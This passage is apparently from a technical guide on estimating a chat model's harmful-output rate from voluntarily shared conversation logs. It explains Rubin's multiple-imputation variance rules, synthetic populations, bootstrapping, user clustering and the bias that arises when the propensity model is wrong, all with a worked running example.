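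It helps to check how well a classifier can separate the collection from the reference sample. If the classifier is nearly always right, most ordinary conversations have no close counterpart in the collection. Suh and Chang's classifier easily recognised HH-RLHF conversations, which suggests that this would be a problem for HH-RLHF, though they did not compare the dataset with a company's full traffic.

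Red-team data can still support an estimate for a narrower population. If the prompts resemble real attacks, an evaluator can estimate how often real attacks succeed, then combine that rate with a count of attacks in the traffic and a separate estimate for all other conversations. The separate estimate has to come from a sample that contains everyday conversations.

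## How Rubin's rules build an interval

In the running example, weighting the log gave an interval from 0.16% to 0.42%, but the calculation treated the mix of traffic as known. The analyst has to estimate the mix from a reference sample, and a different sample would give slightly different weights. Some logged conversations may also lack a covariate used in the propensity model. Rubin's rules add this kind of uncertainty to an ordinary standard error. The analyst repeats the estimate with different plausible values for whatever is unknown and widens the interval according to how much the results differ.

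### Filling in gaps more than once

Rubin devised multiple imputation for datasets with gaps, such as surveys in which people skip questions. *Multiple Imputation* (Murray, 2018) describes the original scheme, in which a statistical agency fills the gaps m times with random draws from a model and releases m completed datasets. The agency does the difficult modelling once, so researchers can analyse each dataset with ordinary methods and standard software, then pool the results with a few formulas.

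The standard version assumes that values are missing at random, meaning that whether a value is missing may depend on what the dataset records but not on the missing value itself. If we treat the harm labels of unshared conversations as missing values, this is the same assumption as ignorable selection.

Suppose a topic classifier failed on some conversations, and 97% of similar conversations are about everyday topics and 3% about sensitive ones. Labeling them all as everyday would remove the sensitive conversations and hide the doubt about which they are. Multiple imputation labels each one sensitive with a probability of 3%, separately in each completed dataset. Because the 3% is itself an estimate, the analyst should first draw the imputation model's parameters from their plausible range for each dataset, and then draw the topics. Murray warns that using the best-fitting parameters every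 time makes the completed datasets too similar, so the final standard error is too small.

### Deriving the variance

Let p̂ⱼ be the estimated harmful-output rate in completed dataset j, and let Vⱼ be its variance, calculated as if the dataset had never had any gaps. The pooled estimate p̄ is the average of the m estimates. The within variance W is the average of the m variances, and the between variance B measures how much the estimates differ:

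W = (V₁ + … + V_m) / m

B = [(p̂₁ − p̄)² + … + (p̂_m − p̄)²] / (m − 1).

The derivation is Bayesian, so it treats the true rate p as uncertain given the data. By the law of total variance,

Var(p | observed data) = E[Var(p | completed data)] + Var(E[p | completed data]),

where the outer expectation and variance run over the plausible ways of filling the gaps. W estimates the first term, which is the uncertainty that would remain if someone supplied the missing values. B estimates the second, which is the uncertainty from not having them. The pooled estimate also averages only m draws instead of infinitely many, which adds a simulation error with variance B/m. The total is

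T = W + (1 + 1/m)B.

The 95% interval is p̄ ± t√T. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution, which is wider than the normal distribution because B is itself an estimate from only m values. Rubin's formula for its degrees of freedom is

ν = (m − 1)(1 + 1/r)², with r = (1 + 1/m)B / W.

If B is small compared with W, ν is very large and t is the usual 1.96. If B is much larger than W, ν is close to m − 1. With five datasets, t would then be 2.78, making the interval over 40% wider than one that used 1.96. Murray also describes a later formula by Barnard and Rubin that works better in samples of moderate size.

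T is reliable only if both of its parts are. If Vⱼ is too small in every dataset, pooling will not correct it. B measures only variation between draws, so it misses any error that all the draws share. According to *Robust variance estimation for multiple imputation using predictive mean matching* (2026), the usual justification of the rules also requires congeniality, meaning that one Bayesian model could produce both the imputations and the analysis.

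### Missing covariates in the log

The use closest to Rubin's original is filling in covariates missing from some logged conversations. The analyst imputes them m times, refits the propensity model on each completed log, calculates the weighted rate and its variance, and pools the results. Refitting is necessary because the imputed values change the weights. If one draw puts 510 sensitive conversations in the log instead of 500, each stands for 196 conversations in the traffic instead of 200.

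In *Adjustment for Biased Sampling Using NHANES Derived Propensity Weights*, Bernstein, Vegetabile and colleagues (2022) applied Rubin's rules to a self-selected registry of 2,749 people, mostly from Southern California, who had signed up to hear about medical research. Sleep data were missing for 576 of them, prescription drug data for 207 and exercise data for 167. The researchers imputed the missing values five times. For each completed version of the registry, they estimated weights by comparing it with a national health survey, then modelled how willingness to take part in nine kinds of research varied by race and ethnicity. After pooling by Rubin's rules, the weighted analysis gave wider intervals than the same analysis without weights, and several differences between groups were no longer statistically significant.

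In this use, B covers only the uncertainty from the missing covariates, so W has to cover the rest, including the uncertainty in the weights. Standard survey software treats weights as fixed, so Bernstein and colleagues derived a variance formula for logistic weights that accounts for the weights being estimated. In their simulations, it gave nearly the same standard errors as the standard formula. Both were close to the true spread of the estimates, while bootstrap standard errors were generally too large. The correction may matter more when the reference sample is small.

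For chat logs, the imputation model should include the harm label. Suppose the topic classifier failed at random on a fifth of the running example's log, including six of the 28 harmful conversations. In the rest of the log, 2.7% of conversations are sensitive, but about 36% of the harmful ones are. A model that ignores the label would almost always mark the six as everyday. Sensitive conversations would then look safer than they are, and the estimated rate would average about 0.26% instead of 0.29%. A model that includes the label would mark about two of the six as sensitive and avoid this bias. The number marked sensitive would vary between draws, and each harmful conversation that moved from everyday to sensitive would raise the estimate by about 0.015 percentage points. B measures the resulting variation in the estimate.

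### Drawing the propensities repeatedly

Even when no covariates are missing, the inclusion probabilities are unknown, so the analyst can treat them as the missing values. The analyst fits a Bayesian propensity model, draws m sets of plausible coefficients from it, turns each set into weights, and calculates the rate and its variance from each set of weights.

Suppose the company in the running example releases a reference sample of 2,000 conversations, of which 200 are sensitive. The estimated share of sensitive traffic is 10%, with a standard error of 0.67 percentage points. A higher share would mean that the 500 sensitive conversations in the log represent more traffic, so their inclusion probability is lower and their weight is higher. Five typical draws might look like this:

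| Sensitive share of traffic | Everyday weight | Sensitive weight | Estimated rate | Variance within the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3% | 49.8 | 206 | 0.296% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 9.1% | 50.5 | 182 | 0.273% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10.0% | 50.0 | 200 | 0.290% | 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10.9% | 49.5 | 218 | 0.307% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 9.7% | 50.2 | 194 | 0.284% | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The pooled rate is 0.29%. W, the average of the last column, is about 4.4 × 10⁻⁷. The variance of the five rates gives B = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, which agrees with a direct calculation. The harm rates of the two kinds differ by 1.9 percentage points, so

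B ≈ (0.02 − 0.001)² × (0.1 × 0.9 / 2,000) = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸.

B would add just under 4% to the variance with many draws, and the factor 1 + 1/m raises this to a little over 4% with five. The standard error is 0.068 percentage points, compared with 0.066 when the traffic mix is known, and ν is about 2,200. After rounding, the interval is still 0.16% to 0.42%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 28 harmful outputs in the log.

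B accounts for more of the total variance as the log grows. With ten times as many shared conversations, W would fall to about 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ while B stayed the same, so B would add 37% to W. However large the log became, the standard error could not fall below 0.013 percentage points without a larger reference sample.

B can be small even when the propensity model is wrong. If the model left out the kind of conversation, all the weights would be equal and every draw would give the raw rate of 0.15%. B would then be zero, even though the estimate would be only about half the true rate.

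### Generating whole populations

The analyst can go further and fill in the entire population. In the running example, each completed dataset would contain a million artificial conversations with covariates and a predicted probability of harm for each. Statisticians call this a synthetic population. Its harmful-output rate is an average over every member, so it has no sampling error. W is therefore zero, and Rubin's formula becomes

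T = (1 + 1/m)B,

with m − 1 degrees of freedom. All the uncertainty has to appear as differences between the synthetic populations, including the uncertainty that W measured in the previous calculation.

It is easy to confuse this rule with another one for synthetic data. Rubin proposed in 1993 that agencies could protect people's privacy by releasing artificial data instead of real records. The agency generates m synthetic populations from a model of the real data and releases a random sample from each. Raghunathan, Reiter and Rubin worked out the theory of pooling estimates from such samples in 2003. The rule subtracts W:

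T = (1 + 1/m)B − W.

The subtraction is necessary because B contains an extra source of variation. As *G-formula for causal inference via multiple imputation* (2023) explains, estimates from these datasets differ partly because the real data leave the answer uncertain and partly because each dataset is a new random sample. If A is the variance due to the limited real data, B is on average A + W. The variance of the pooled estimate is A plus B/m, where B/m accounts for using only m datasets. Replacing A with its estimate, B − W, gives the formula above, (B − W) + B/m. If each dataset is a whole population, W is zero and this rule agrees with Rubin's original one.

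| What each dataset contains | Total variance |
|---|---|
| Real data with the gaps filled in | W + (1 + 1/m)B |
| Real records with some values replaced for privacy | W + B/m |
| A random sample from a synthetic population | (1 + 1/m)B − W |
| A whole synthetic population | (1 + 1/m)B |

*Inference With Combining Rules From Multiple Differentially Private Synthetic Datasets* (2024) gives the rule for partly replaced records. With such records, the agency started with complete data, so W already covers the uncertainty and B adds only the simulation error.

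Subtracting W by mistake in the example with drawn propensities would give a variance of about −4.2 × 10⁻⁷, and the analyst would notice the error because a variance cannot be negative. Adding W when the rule requires subtraction is harder to spot. If an agency released many synthetic samples of 18,500 conversations based on the running example's data, this mistake would make the interval about 30% too wide. But a negative variance does not always mean that the analyst chose the wrong rule. *Fully Synthetic Data for Complex Surveys* (2023) notes that the 2003 formula can produce one even when it is the right choice, particularly with few datasets. *Advancing Microdata Privacy Protection* (2023) points to an alternative that avoids negative values.

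*A simplified approach to generating synthetic data for disclosure control* (2014) adds that the totals of even whole synthetic populations vary at random. For a million conversations with randomly drawn harm labels, this variance is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁹, less than 1% of the total variance in the running example, so treating W as zero is reasonable at this scale.

### From two samples to a synthetic population

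In *Robust Model-based Inference for Non-Probability Samples*, Rafei, Elliott and Flannagan (2022) give a full procedure, developed for data on car-crash injuries, for pooling synthetic populations. The procedure starts with a bootstrap, which imitates a repeat of the study by drawing at random, with replacement, from the data already collected. For a log of 18,500 conversations, the analyst draws 18,500 times, so some conversations appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst resamples the reference sample separately, following its original design.

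The next step uses a Pólya urn to expand the resampled reference sample to the size of the population. The urn starts with the sample's 2,000 conversations. Each step draws one and returns it with a copy, until the urn holds a million. Each draw makes similar conversations more likely later, so chance differences early on persist. One urn may end with 9.4% sensitive conversations and another with 10.5%. If the reference conversations have unequal weights, the first draw picks each in proportion to the number of unsampled conversations it represents, which is its weight minus one.

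The analyst then adds the resampled log to the synthetic population and fits a logistic regression to distinguish the two. The odds of "log" against "population" estimate the inclusion probability. With 18,000 everyday conversations in the log and 900,000 in the population, the odds are 2%. The earlier odds formula multiplied by each conversation's probability of entering the reference sample. Here that probability is one, because the whole synthetic population serves as the reference sample.

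An outcome model fitted to the resampled log then predicts harm for every member of the synthetic population. The model uses the covariates, the design variables of the reference sample (such as its weights) and the estimated inclusion probability. Rafei and colleagues include this probability through a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth curve without assuming a particular formula. The process works much like matching conversations with similar chances of being shared.

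Using the inclusion probability as a predictor in the outcome model makes the estimate doubly robust. Suppose the outcome model omits whether a conversation is everyday or sensitive, but the propensity model correctly gives inclusion probabilities of 2% for everyday conversations and 0.5% for sensitive ones. The outcome model can still estimate that harm occurs in 0.1% of conversations with a 2% inclusion probability and in 2% of those with a 0.5% inclusion probability. Applying these rates to the synthetic population gives an overall rate of about 0.29%. This works because, under ignorable selection, conversations with the same inclusion probability have the same average harm whether or not they are in the log, even if they differ in other ways.

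The estimated rate for one synthetic population of size N is

p̂ = [Σ_log (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) + Σ_population ŷᵢ] / N,

where ŷᵢ is the predicted probability of harm. The first sum replaces predictions with actual labels for the conversations in the log. Unlike the earlier doubly robust estimate, this one does not divide the errors by the inclusion probability. The inclusion probability affects the estimate only through the predictions, which makes extreme values less damaging.

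In their simulations, Rafei and colleagues ran 50 bootstrap rounds and built ten synthetic populations in each. They averaged the ten estimates within each round and applied T = (1 + 1/m)B to the 50 averages, with m = 50. The degrees of freedom are either m − 1 or the number of clusters in the reference sample minus the number of strata, whichever is smaller. Clusters are groups that the survey samples together, such as the people in one district, and strata are the categories within which it chooses clusters. The simulated survey had 100 clusters in 50 strata, a difference of 50, so the degrees of freedom were m − 1 = 49 and the multiplier was about 2.01.

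Fitting models to 500 populations takes a lot of computing, though if there are only a few kinds of conversation, an analyst can work with counts instead of a million records. Pooling also produces a symmetric interval, which may fit badly if the plausible rates have a long tail on one side. *Robust and Efficient Bayesian Inference for Non-Probability Samples* (Rafei, Elliott and Flannagan, 2022) addresses both problems by predicting outcomes only for members of the two samples and using the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the draws as the interval. Estimating those percentiles well takes far more than 50 draws, whereas Rubin's rules need only a mean and a variance.

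### What the bootstrap contributes

Since W is zero, the interval omits any source of uncertainty that is held fixed across rounds. Suppose the analyst resamples the reference sample but not the log. The predicted harm rates are then the same in every round, 0.1% for everyday conversations and 2% for sensitive ones, as though they were known exactly. B includes only the uncertainty about the traffic mix, so it is 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ when it should be about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. The interval extends 0.025 percentage points on either side of the estimate instead of 0.13. Across repeated studies, about 29% of such intervals would contain the true rate, even though the estimate is unbiased.

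Omitting the other bootstrap can also be a serious mistake. When Rafei and colleagues built synthetic populations directly from the reference sample, without resampling it, they substantially understated the variance, and their intervals contained the true mean too rarely. The bias of the estimates did not change. The urn still makes the populations vary, but averaging ten of them removes nine tenths of that variance. The urn also treats the members of the reference sample as separate draws, even if the survey selected them in clusters.

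In the running example, skipping the reference bootstrap would matter little, because the traffic mix accounts for less than 4% of the variance. It would matter more in the simulated survey, which had 1,000 members, ten from each cluster. Members of the same cluster tended to have similar outcomes, so the survey contained less information than 1,000 independent draws.

Rafei and colleagues therefore resample whole clusters. If a stratum has c clusters in the sample, they draw c − 1 of them with replacement in each round and multiply their weights by c/(c − 1). With two clusters per stratum, they keep one and double its weight. Drawing two from two would understate the variance by half, because half of the resamples would equal the original and the other half would contain the same cluster twice.

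### Many conversations from one user

In chat data, the natural cluster is the user. Someone in a crisis may have ten conversations about it, and a model that handles one badly may well handle the others badly too, so these conversations give less evidence about the harmful-output rate than ten from different people. Rafei and colleagues assumed that members of the self-selected sample entered independently, so they resampled members one by one. For a log in which people consent only once, the analyst should resample users, keeping or dropping all of a user's conversations together.

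A standard approximation shows how much this can matter. If each user contributes k conversations and c is now the correlation between the harm labels of two conversations from the same user, clustering multiplies the variance by

1 + (k − 1)c.

Suppose the running example's 500 sensitive conversations come from 50 users with ten each, and c is 0.2, the within-cluster value Rafei and colleagues used in their simulations. Clustering then makes the variance from sensitive conversations 2.8 times as large. If the everyday conversations all come from different people, the standard error of the overall rate rises from 0.067 to 0.108 percentage points, and the interval becomes 0.08% to 0.50%. An analyst who ignored the clustering would still report 0.16% to 0.42%, and only about 78% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

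Even a weak correlation between conversations from the same person can substantially increase the variance when each person contributes many. The 300 donors in the study by Karnam and colleagues gave 138,000 conversations, an average of 460 each. If everyone had given exactly 460 and the correlation were only 0.01, the variance would be 5.6 times as large as with independent conversations, and the collection would be only as precise as about 25,000 independent ones. The problem is smaller for most of WildChat, because few of its users have more than one conversation, but each burst of automated template prompts in its later months should count as one cluster.

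The reference sample may need the same treatment, depending on how the company draws it. If the company draws 2,000 conversations at random from a million and no user accounts for much of the traffic, few users will appear more than once, so resampling conversations is adequate. If it draws 200 users and releases the covariates of all their conversations, the analyst has to resample users. This requires an identifier that links each user's conversations, because an outsider otherwise cannot tell whether 500 conversations came from 500 people or 50. The identifier can be a random code that does not reveal who the user is.

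## When Rubin's variance is wrong though the estimate is sound

If selection is ignorable and the propensity model is right, the weighted estimate is correct on average. The interval can still be wrong if Rubin's variance, T, differs from the true variance of the pooled estimate. If T is too small, the interval misses the true rate too often. If T is too large, the interval covers the true rate often enough but is wider than necessary, so a real improvement between model versions may go unnoticed.

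### The covariance that T leaves out

Let p̂_c be the estimate the analyst would get if nothing were missing. The pooled estimate p̄ equals p̂_c plus the error from filling the gaps, so its variance is

Var(p̄) = Var(p̂_c) + Var(p̄ − p̂_c) + 2 Cov(p̄ − p̂_c, p̂_c).

W estimates the first term and (1 + 1/m)B estimates the second, but nothing in T estimates the third, the covariance, as Yang and Kim (2015) point out in *A note on multiple imputation for method of moments estimation*. T is therefore too large when the covariance is negative and too small when it is positive.

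Suppose an analyst imputes missing harm labels from the observed ones. If the missing labels happen to include unusually many harmful outputs, p̂_c is high but the imputed labels don't reflect the excess, so p̄ falls below p̂_c. This lowers the covariance. If the observed labels happen to include unusually many, the imputed labels reproduce the excess and p̄ rises above p̂_c, which raises the covariance. T is correct when these two effects cancel.

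### Proper imputation and congeniality

Rubin required imputations to be "proper", which Murray reduces to three main conditions. When the underlying data are fixed and only the pattern of missing values varies, the pooled estimate should average to the complete-data estimate, the within-imputation variance W should average to the complete-data variance, and the between-imputation variance B should match the variance of the pooled estimate. Imputations are proper only for a particular quantity, so the same completed logs can give a good interval for one rate and a bad one for another.

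Xiao-Li Meng introduced congeniality in 1994 to explain why T sometimes fails. The imputation and the analysis are congenial if there is a Bayesian model whose posterior mean and variance for the rate, given complete data, equal the analyst's estimate and variance, and whose predictions for the missing values match the imputer's. When they are congenial, the covariance is zero in large samples.

Xie and Meng wrote in 2017 that uncongeniality is "the rule not the exception". It is most likely when a company imputes the missing values and outsiders analyse the completed data, but *Reference based multiple imputation* (2021) describes it in clinical trials where the same person does the imputation and the analysis.

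In *Bootstrap Inference for Multiple Imputation under Uncongeniality and Misspecification*, Bartlett and Hughes (2019) simulated such a trial with 500 patients and half of the outcomes missing. They imputed the missing outcomes of treated patients as if those patients had moved to the control group. This assumption adds information that the analysis does not use, so T overestimated the pooled estimate's variance. The 95% intervals covered the true value 99.7% of the time.

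T can also be too small. In one of Yang and Kim's simulations, the imputation model was correctly specified as a straight line through the origin. When the missing outcomes belonged mostly to cases with large covariate values, small errors in the slope became large errors in the imputed values, so T was 20% too small and coverage was 91%. T was almost twice the true variance when the missing outcomes belonged mostly to cases with small values. An analyst who predicts harm in very long conversations from a log of mostly short ones risks underestimating the variance.

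Murray advises making the imputation model more flexible than the analysis. If Rubin's variance T is then wrong, it tends to be too large, provided that the analyst's estimate is self-efficient, meaning that discarding relevant data cannot improve it.

### A proportion can fail where a mean succeeds

Kim showed in 2011 that imputations can be congenial for estimating a mean but not for estimating a proportion. Yang and Kim give an example with 200 cases, about 40% of them missing the outcome. They imputed the outcome from a correct normal regression model, then estimated the mean outcome and the share of cases with an outcome below 1. For the mean, T was within about 1% of the true variance. For the share, it was 21% to 24% too large, and the 95% intervals covered the true value 98% of the time.

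The analyst estimates the share by counting the cases below 1. The normal model uses every observed value, including those far from 1, to estimate the shape of the whole distribution, so its imputations contain information that a count ignores. If values are missing completely at random, with a fraction f observed, T is too large by

2f(1 − f) × [Var(count) − Var(model)],

where the two variances are those of the share estimated from the observed cases by counting and by fitting the model. The error disappears only if counting is as precise as fitting the model.

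Whether Rubin's variance is wrong for a harmful-output rate depends on how the labels arise. Suppose graders give each output a severity score, and an output counts as harmful above some cutoff. Imputing missing scores from a normal model and then counting those above the cutoff makes the variance wrong. If graders instead answer yes or no, the rate is the mean of the labels. When missing labels are imputed by logistic regression with an intercept, Yang and Kim's general formula gives zero error in Rubin's variance for the unweighted rate.

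Yang and Kim also offer a correction that requires imputing values for the cases with observed outcomes as well as those without. It brought the error in the variance below 2% in the same simulation, but the imputer has to produce and store the extra values.

### Weighting after imputation

Weighted estimates are often not self-efficient, because a few heavily weighted cases can add more noise than information. Guan and Yang (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Causal Inference with Multiple Imputation Using Martingale*, measured the consequence in simulated studies of 3,000 people. They imputed a covariate that was missing for about 45% of the people, then estimated the effect of a treatment by weighting people by the inverse of their chance of receiving it.

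In units of 0.0001, the complete-data variance was 62, the variance added by imputation was 22 and the covariance was −9. The true variance includes twice the covariance, so it was 62 + 22 − 18 = 66, while Rubin's two terms add up to 84. Rubin's total variance T was 26% to 30% too large, depending on the number of imputations, and coverage was about 96%. For the doubly robust estimate, the covariance was close to zero and T was within 4% of the true variance. This gives an analyst who imputes missing topics in a log a reason to prefer the doubly robust estimate even when the propensity model is right.

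### Counting the uncertainty in the propensities twice

When the analyst draws the propensities repeatedly, the propensities are the missing values, and p̂_c is the estimate that uses the true ones. Estimated propensities often give a more precise result than the true ones, so not knowing the true propensities does not necessarily add variance.

In the running example, suppose that by chance users share 550 sensitive conversations in a month instead of 500, and that 11 have harmful outputs. At the true weight of 200, these conversations appear to represent 110,000 in the traffic, 2,200 of them harmful. An analyst who knows that the traffic contains 100,000 sensitive conversations estimates an inclusion probability of 0.55% and a weight of about 182, which gives the correct total of 2,000 harmful conversations. *Semi-supervised learning and the question of true versus estimated propensity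 scores* (2020) attributes the gain partly to this correction of chance imbalances and partly to the fact that weighting by fitted propensities acts to some extent like a regression on covariates that predict the outcome.

Write V for the variance with the true propensities and D for the variance of the difference between the two estimates. If the propensity model is correct and the analyst fits it by maximum likelihood, the covariance in the earlier formula is −D in large samples. The variance with fitted propensities is then

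V + D − 2D = V − D.

If W treats the weights as fixed, it estimates V. Drawing the propensities from their posterior distribution gives a B of about D. With many draws, Rubin's rules therefore give V + D. This is too large by 2D, because fitting the weights lowers the variance from V to V − D. *A Bayesian view of doubly robust causal inference* (2017) makes the same objection to two-step Bayesian methods, which introduce "an additional variance component" although estimating the propensities should reduce the variance.

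For the running example, with the traffic mix known,

D = Σ_k (m_k − p)² × N_k(1 − π_k)/π_k / N²,

where k is the kind of conversation, m_k its harmful share, N_k its number of conversations and π_k its inclusion probability. This gives D = 6 × 10⁻⁹, compared with V = 4.4 × 10⁻⁷. Fitting the propensities lowers the variance by only 1.4%, and counting D twice makes the interval about 1.4% too wide. If the analyst divides by the known population size instead of the sum of the weights, both figures are 1.8%.

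The effect is small because harms are rare. D depends on the squares of the harmful shares, while most of the variance is roughly proportional to the shares themselves. *On true versus estimated propensity scores for treatment effect estimation* (2023) finds the same pattern in treatment studies, where the advantage of fitted propensities grows as average outcomes move away from zero. When the averages are zero, the true propensities can give the lower variance. If half of the sensitive outputs in the running example were harmful, T would be about 2.6 times the true variance and the interval more than 60% too wide. Double counting therefore matters more for common outcomes, such as refusals on sensitive topics, than for severe harms.

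The reduction in variance also has conditions. Su, Mou and colleagues (2023), in *When is the estimated propensity score better?*, prove it for correctly specified logistic propensity models with few covariates relative to the sample size. With d covariates, the sample size must be at least of order d², because in smaller samples a bias that grows with d can outweigh the gain. Their corrected estimate lowers the requirement to order d^1.5. Both results assume that propensities are bounded away from zero, and the required sample grows as the smallest propensity falls, so more data is needed when some groups seldom share their logs.

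Analysts cannot always ignore uncertainty in the propensities. In the simulations in *Propensity Score Propagation* (2026), treating fitted propensities as known gave 95% intervals that covered the true value only 57% to 74% of the time. Part of the shortfall came from finite-sample bias, which the large-sample argument leaves out. Generating many sets of propensities and taking the union of the resulting intervals gave valid coverage in every simulated setting.

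### What the reference sample adds

The calculation above assumes that the analyst knows the traffic mix exactly. Using a reference sample instead adds uncertainty that fitting the propensities does not remove. If the company draws that sample independently of the log, chance errors in the two are uncorrelated and contribute nothing to the covariance, so the analyst should add the reference sample's variance in full.

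With 2,000 reference conversations, this variance is 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. A Bayesian model that treats both the traffic mix and the act of sharing as uncertain would give a B of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, of which 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ is necessary and 0.6 × 10⁻⁸ is the D that Rubin's rules count twice. The five draws shown earlier for the running example avoid this error because only the traffic mix varies between them and the variance within each draw compares outputs of the same kind, so their interval of 0.16% to 0.42% needs no correction.

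Dropping B altogether would do little harm in a log of this size but more in a larger one. With ten times as many shared conversations, an interval that left out the variance from the reference sample would have about 91% coverage. Counting D twice would make the interval only about 1% too wide.

### Matching after imputation

Some analysts match cases instead of weighting them. In *Propensity score matching after multiple imputation when a confounder has missing data* (2023), Ségalas, Leyrat and colleagues simulated studies of 10,000 patients, 10% to 30% of whom received a treatment. One covariate was missing for about 15% of patients. In each of 20 completed datasets, they paired every treated patient with an untreated one of similar estimated propensity and discarded everyone else. Under Rubin's rules, coverage was around 99% and rose with the share of patients discarded.

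The imputed values affect which patients the procedure matches, so each completed dataset yields a somewhat different sample. B includes the resulting variation. But W already allows for the randomness of a sample of that size, so T counts it twice. The statistician Jerome Reiter devised a correction for a similar problem with measurement error. The imputer draws m sets of parameters and creates r completed datasets from each. The variance is

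T_R = W + (1 + 1/m)B − (1 + 1/r)U,

where B now compares the averages from different parameter draws and U is the variance between datasets from the same draw. The correction brought coverage close to 95%, but Ségalas and colleagues had to match and analyse 200 datasets instead of 20.

Weighting kept everyone in the sample and gave coverage near 95% without a correction. This is compatible with Guan and Yang's 96%, because they had three times as many missing values, and 95% and 96% are hard to tell apart in a simulation with 1,000 repetitions. Matching each reference conversation to one shared conversation would discard most of a chat log, so analysts with imputed covariates should be especially careful with matching.

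### The Robins–Wang variance

In 2000, Robins and Wang published a formula that includes the missing covariance and does not require congeniality. For a single quantity estimated from n records, it is

V_RW = (Ω + κΛκᵀ + C) / (nτ²).

Ω is the variance of the records' contributions to the estimate, after averaging each over the imputations. Λ measures the uncertainty in the parameters of the imputation model, and κ measures how strongly the analysis depends on those parameters. C is the covariance between the two sources and can be positive or negative. It arises because the imputation model and the estimate use the same records. τ converts the result to the scale of the estimate, and is 1 for an unweighted share.

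The formula has rarely been used because it requires details of the imputation model that the completed datasets do not provide. In October 2026, Yu, D'Agostino McGowan and Williamson released software for it and tested it in *Robust variance estimation for multiple imputation using predictive mean matching*. In one set of simulations, the analysis estimated how an outcome rose with age among children at a daycare centre. The outcome was missing for 60% of the toddlers but none of the infants. The imputation model assumed that the outcome was equally noisy at every age.

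In samples of 1,000, the 95% intervals from Rubin's rules covered the true value 72% of the time when the toddlers' outcomes were noisier than the infants', and 99.9% of the time when the noise decreased with age. The estimates were almost unbiased in both cases, so the problem was the variance estimate. The Robins–Wang intervals had about 95% coverage in both cases, although their coverage fell to 90% in some settings with only 150 children.

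Rubin's variance can be wrong for a severity score even when the estimate is sound, for example if scores vary more in sensitive conversations and more of those scores are missing. This particular problem can't arise with a yes-or-no harm label, because the label's variance follows from its mean.

A second set of simulations is closer to a common analysis of chat logs, in which an analyst imputes missing topics and then estimates the harmful-output rate among sensitive conversations. In both, imputed values affect which records are included. The simulations imitated health records in which researchers had checked the exposure and outcome for only a quarter of patients, and the analysis included only patients whose exposure, often imputed, exceeded a threshold. With the standard imputation model, Rubin's standard errors were 39% to 52% too large and coverage was about 99%. The new software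 covers linear and logistic regression, so an analyst who also estimates propensities would have to derive further terms.

### Bootstrapping the whole procedure

Resampling can capture the covariance without a formula if the analyst resamples first and imputes afterwards. Each resample then changes both the imputation model and the estimate, as a new study would. If the analyst imputes first and bootstraps each completed dataset, the imputation model stays fixed within each dataset, so the covariance is missed again. Bartlett and Hughes compared both orders against Rubin's rules. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals.

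| Simulation | Rubin's rules | Impute, then bootstrap | Bootstrap, then impute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of men only, imputation from both sexes | 98.2% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Noise differs between men and women | 91.3% | 92.1% | 94.1% |
| Analysis allows an interaction that imputation omits | 97.3% | 97.2% | 94.0% |
| Trial with outcomes imputed from the control group | 99.7% | 99.7% | 94.8% |

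The last column uses a method by von Hippel and Bartlett that needs only two imputations per resample. With K resamples and m imputations of each, the estimate is the average of all Km results and its variance is

V_boot = (1 + 1/K)(S_b − S_w)/m + S_w/(Km).

S_w is the average variance between imputations of the same resample, and S_b is m times the variance of the resamples' average estimates. Subtracting S_w removes the noise from using so few imputations. Bartlett and Hughes used 200 resamples, each imputed twice, so they analysed 400 datasets where Rubin's rules used ten. In the trial simulation, the intervals were 39% narrower than Rubin's. Taking percentiles of the bootstrap estimates also works, but needs more imputations per resample. With only one imputation per resample, coverage was 98% to 99%.

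For a chat log, each bootstrap round should resample both the log and the reference sample before imputing the missing covariates and refitting the propensity model. The synthetic-population method of Rafei and colleagues already repeats its modelling in every round. Because it has no separate W, it does not count the uncertainty in the propensities twice. Computing time grows quickly if each round involves a slow model. Guan and Yang's alternative avoids repeated imputation by multiplying each record's estimated contribution to the error by a random number with mean zero and variance one. Its intervals had 94% to 95% coverage for weighted estimates, but like the Robins–Wang formula, it requires details of the imputation model.

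### A conservative rule that needs only W and B

An outsider who has only the completed datasets can still allow for the worst possible covariance. Two quantities with standard deviations √W and √B cannot have a sum whose standard deviation exceeds √W + √B. Xie and Meng therefore proposed

T_XM = (√W + √B)² + B/m.

The rule takes no more work than Rubin's formula. It widens the interval most when W and B are equal, by about 41% with many imputations. Even a small B can matter, because the rule adds its square root. In the running example with five draws, B is less than 4% of W, but the rule widens the interval by 17%, from 0.16%–0.42% to 0.13%–0.45%. That extra width is unnecessary here, since B comes from an independent reference sample and the covariance is zero. The rule is more useful when a company releases imputed logs without describing how it filled the gaps.

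Xie and Meng's guarantee assumes that the imputer's family of models includes the true one. Murray quotes Reiter's observation that very low coverage results more often from imputations that bias the estimate than from errors in T, and says his own experience has been partly the same.

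## What happens to the interval when the propensity model is wrong

The corrections in the previous section change an interval's width but not its centre. If the propensity model is wrong, the centre is usually in the wrong place, and a 95% interval may contain the true rate far less than 95% of the time.

### The value the estimate approaches

As the log and the reference sample grow, the weighted estimate settles on a fixed value, which need not be the true rate. Write πᵢ for the real inclusion probability of conversation i, and πᵢ* for the probability that the fitted model approaches with unlimited data. Conversation i enters the log with probability πᵢ and then receives the weight 1/πᵢ*, so the estimate approaches

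p* = Σ_U rᵢyᵢ / Σ_U rᵢ, with rᵢ = πᵢ/πᵢ*.

If the model is right, every rᵢ is 1 and p* equals the true rate p. Otherwise the bias is

b = p* − p = Cov(r, y) / r̄,

where r̄ is the average of the ratios and the covariance is taken over the whole population.

A wrong propensity model does not bias the estimate if its errors are unrelated to harm. Suppose French speakers share conversations twice as often as everyone else and the model ignores this. The estimate stays unbiased as long as French speakers receive harmful outputs at the same rate as other users. It becomes biased when the underweighted conversations are more or less harmful than average.

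In the running example, a model that leaves out the kind of conversation gives every conversation an inclusion probability of 1.85%. The ratio r is then 1.08 for everyday conversations and 0.27 for sensitive ones, which are 20 times as likely to be harmful. The estimate approaches 0.15% instead of 0.29%, a bias of −0.14 percentage points.

### Why Rubin's variance does not include the bias

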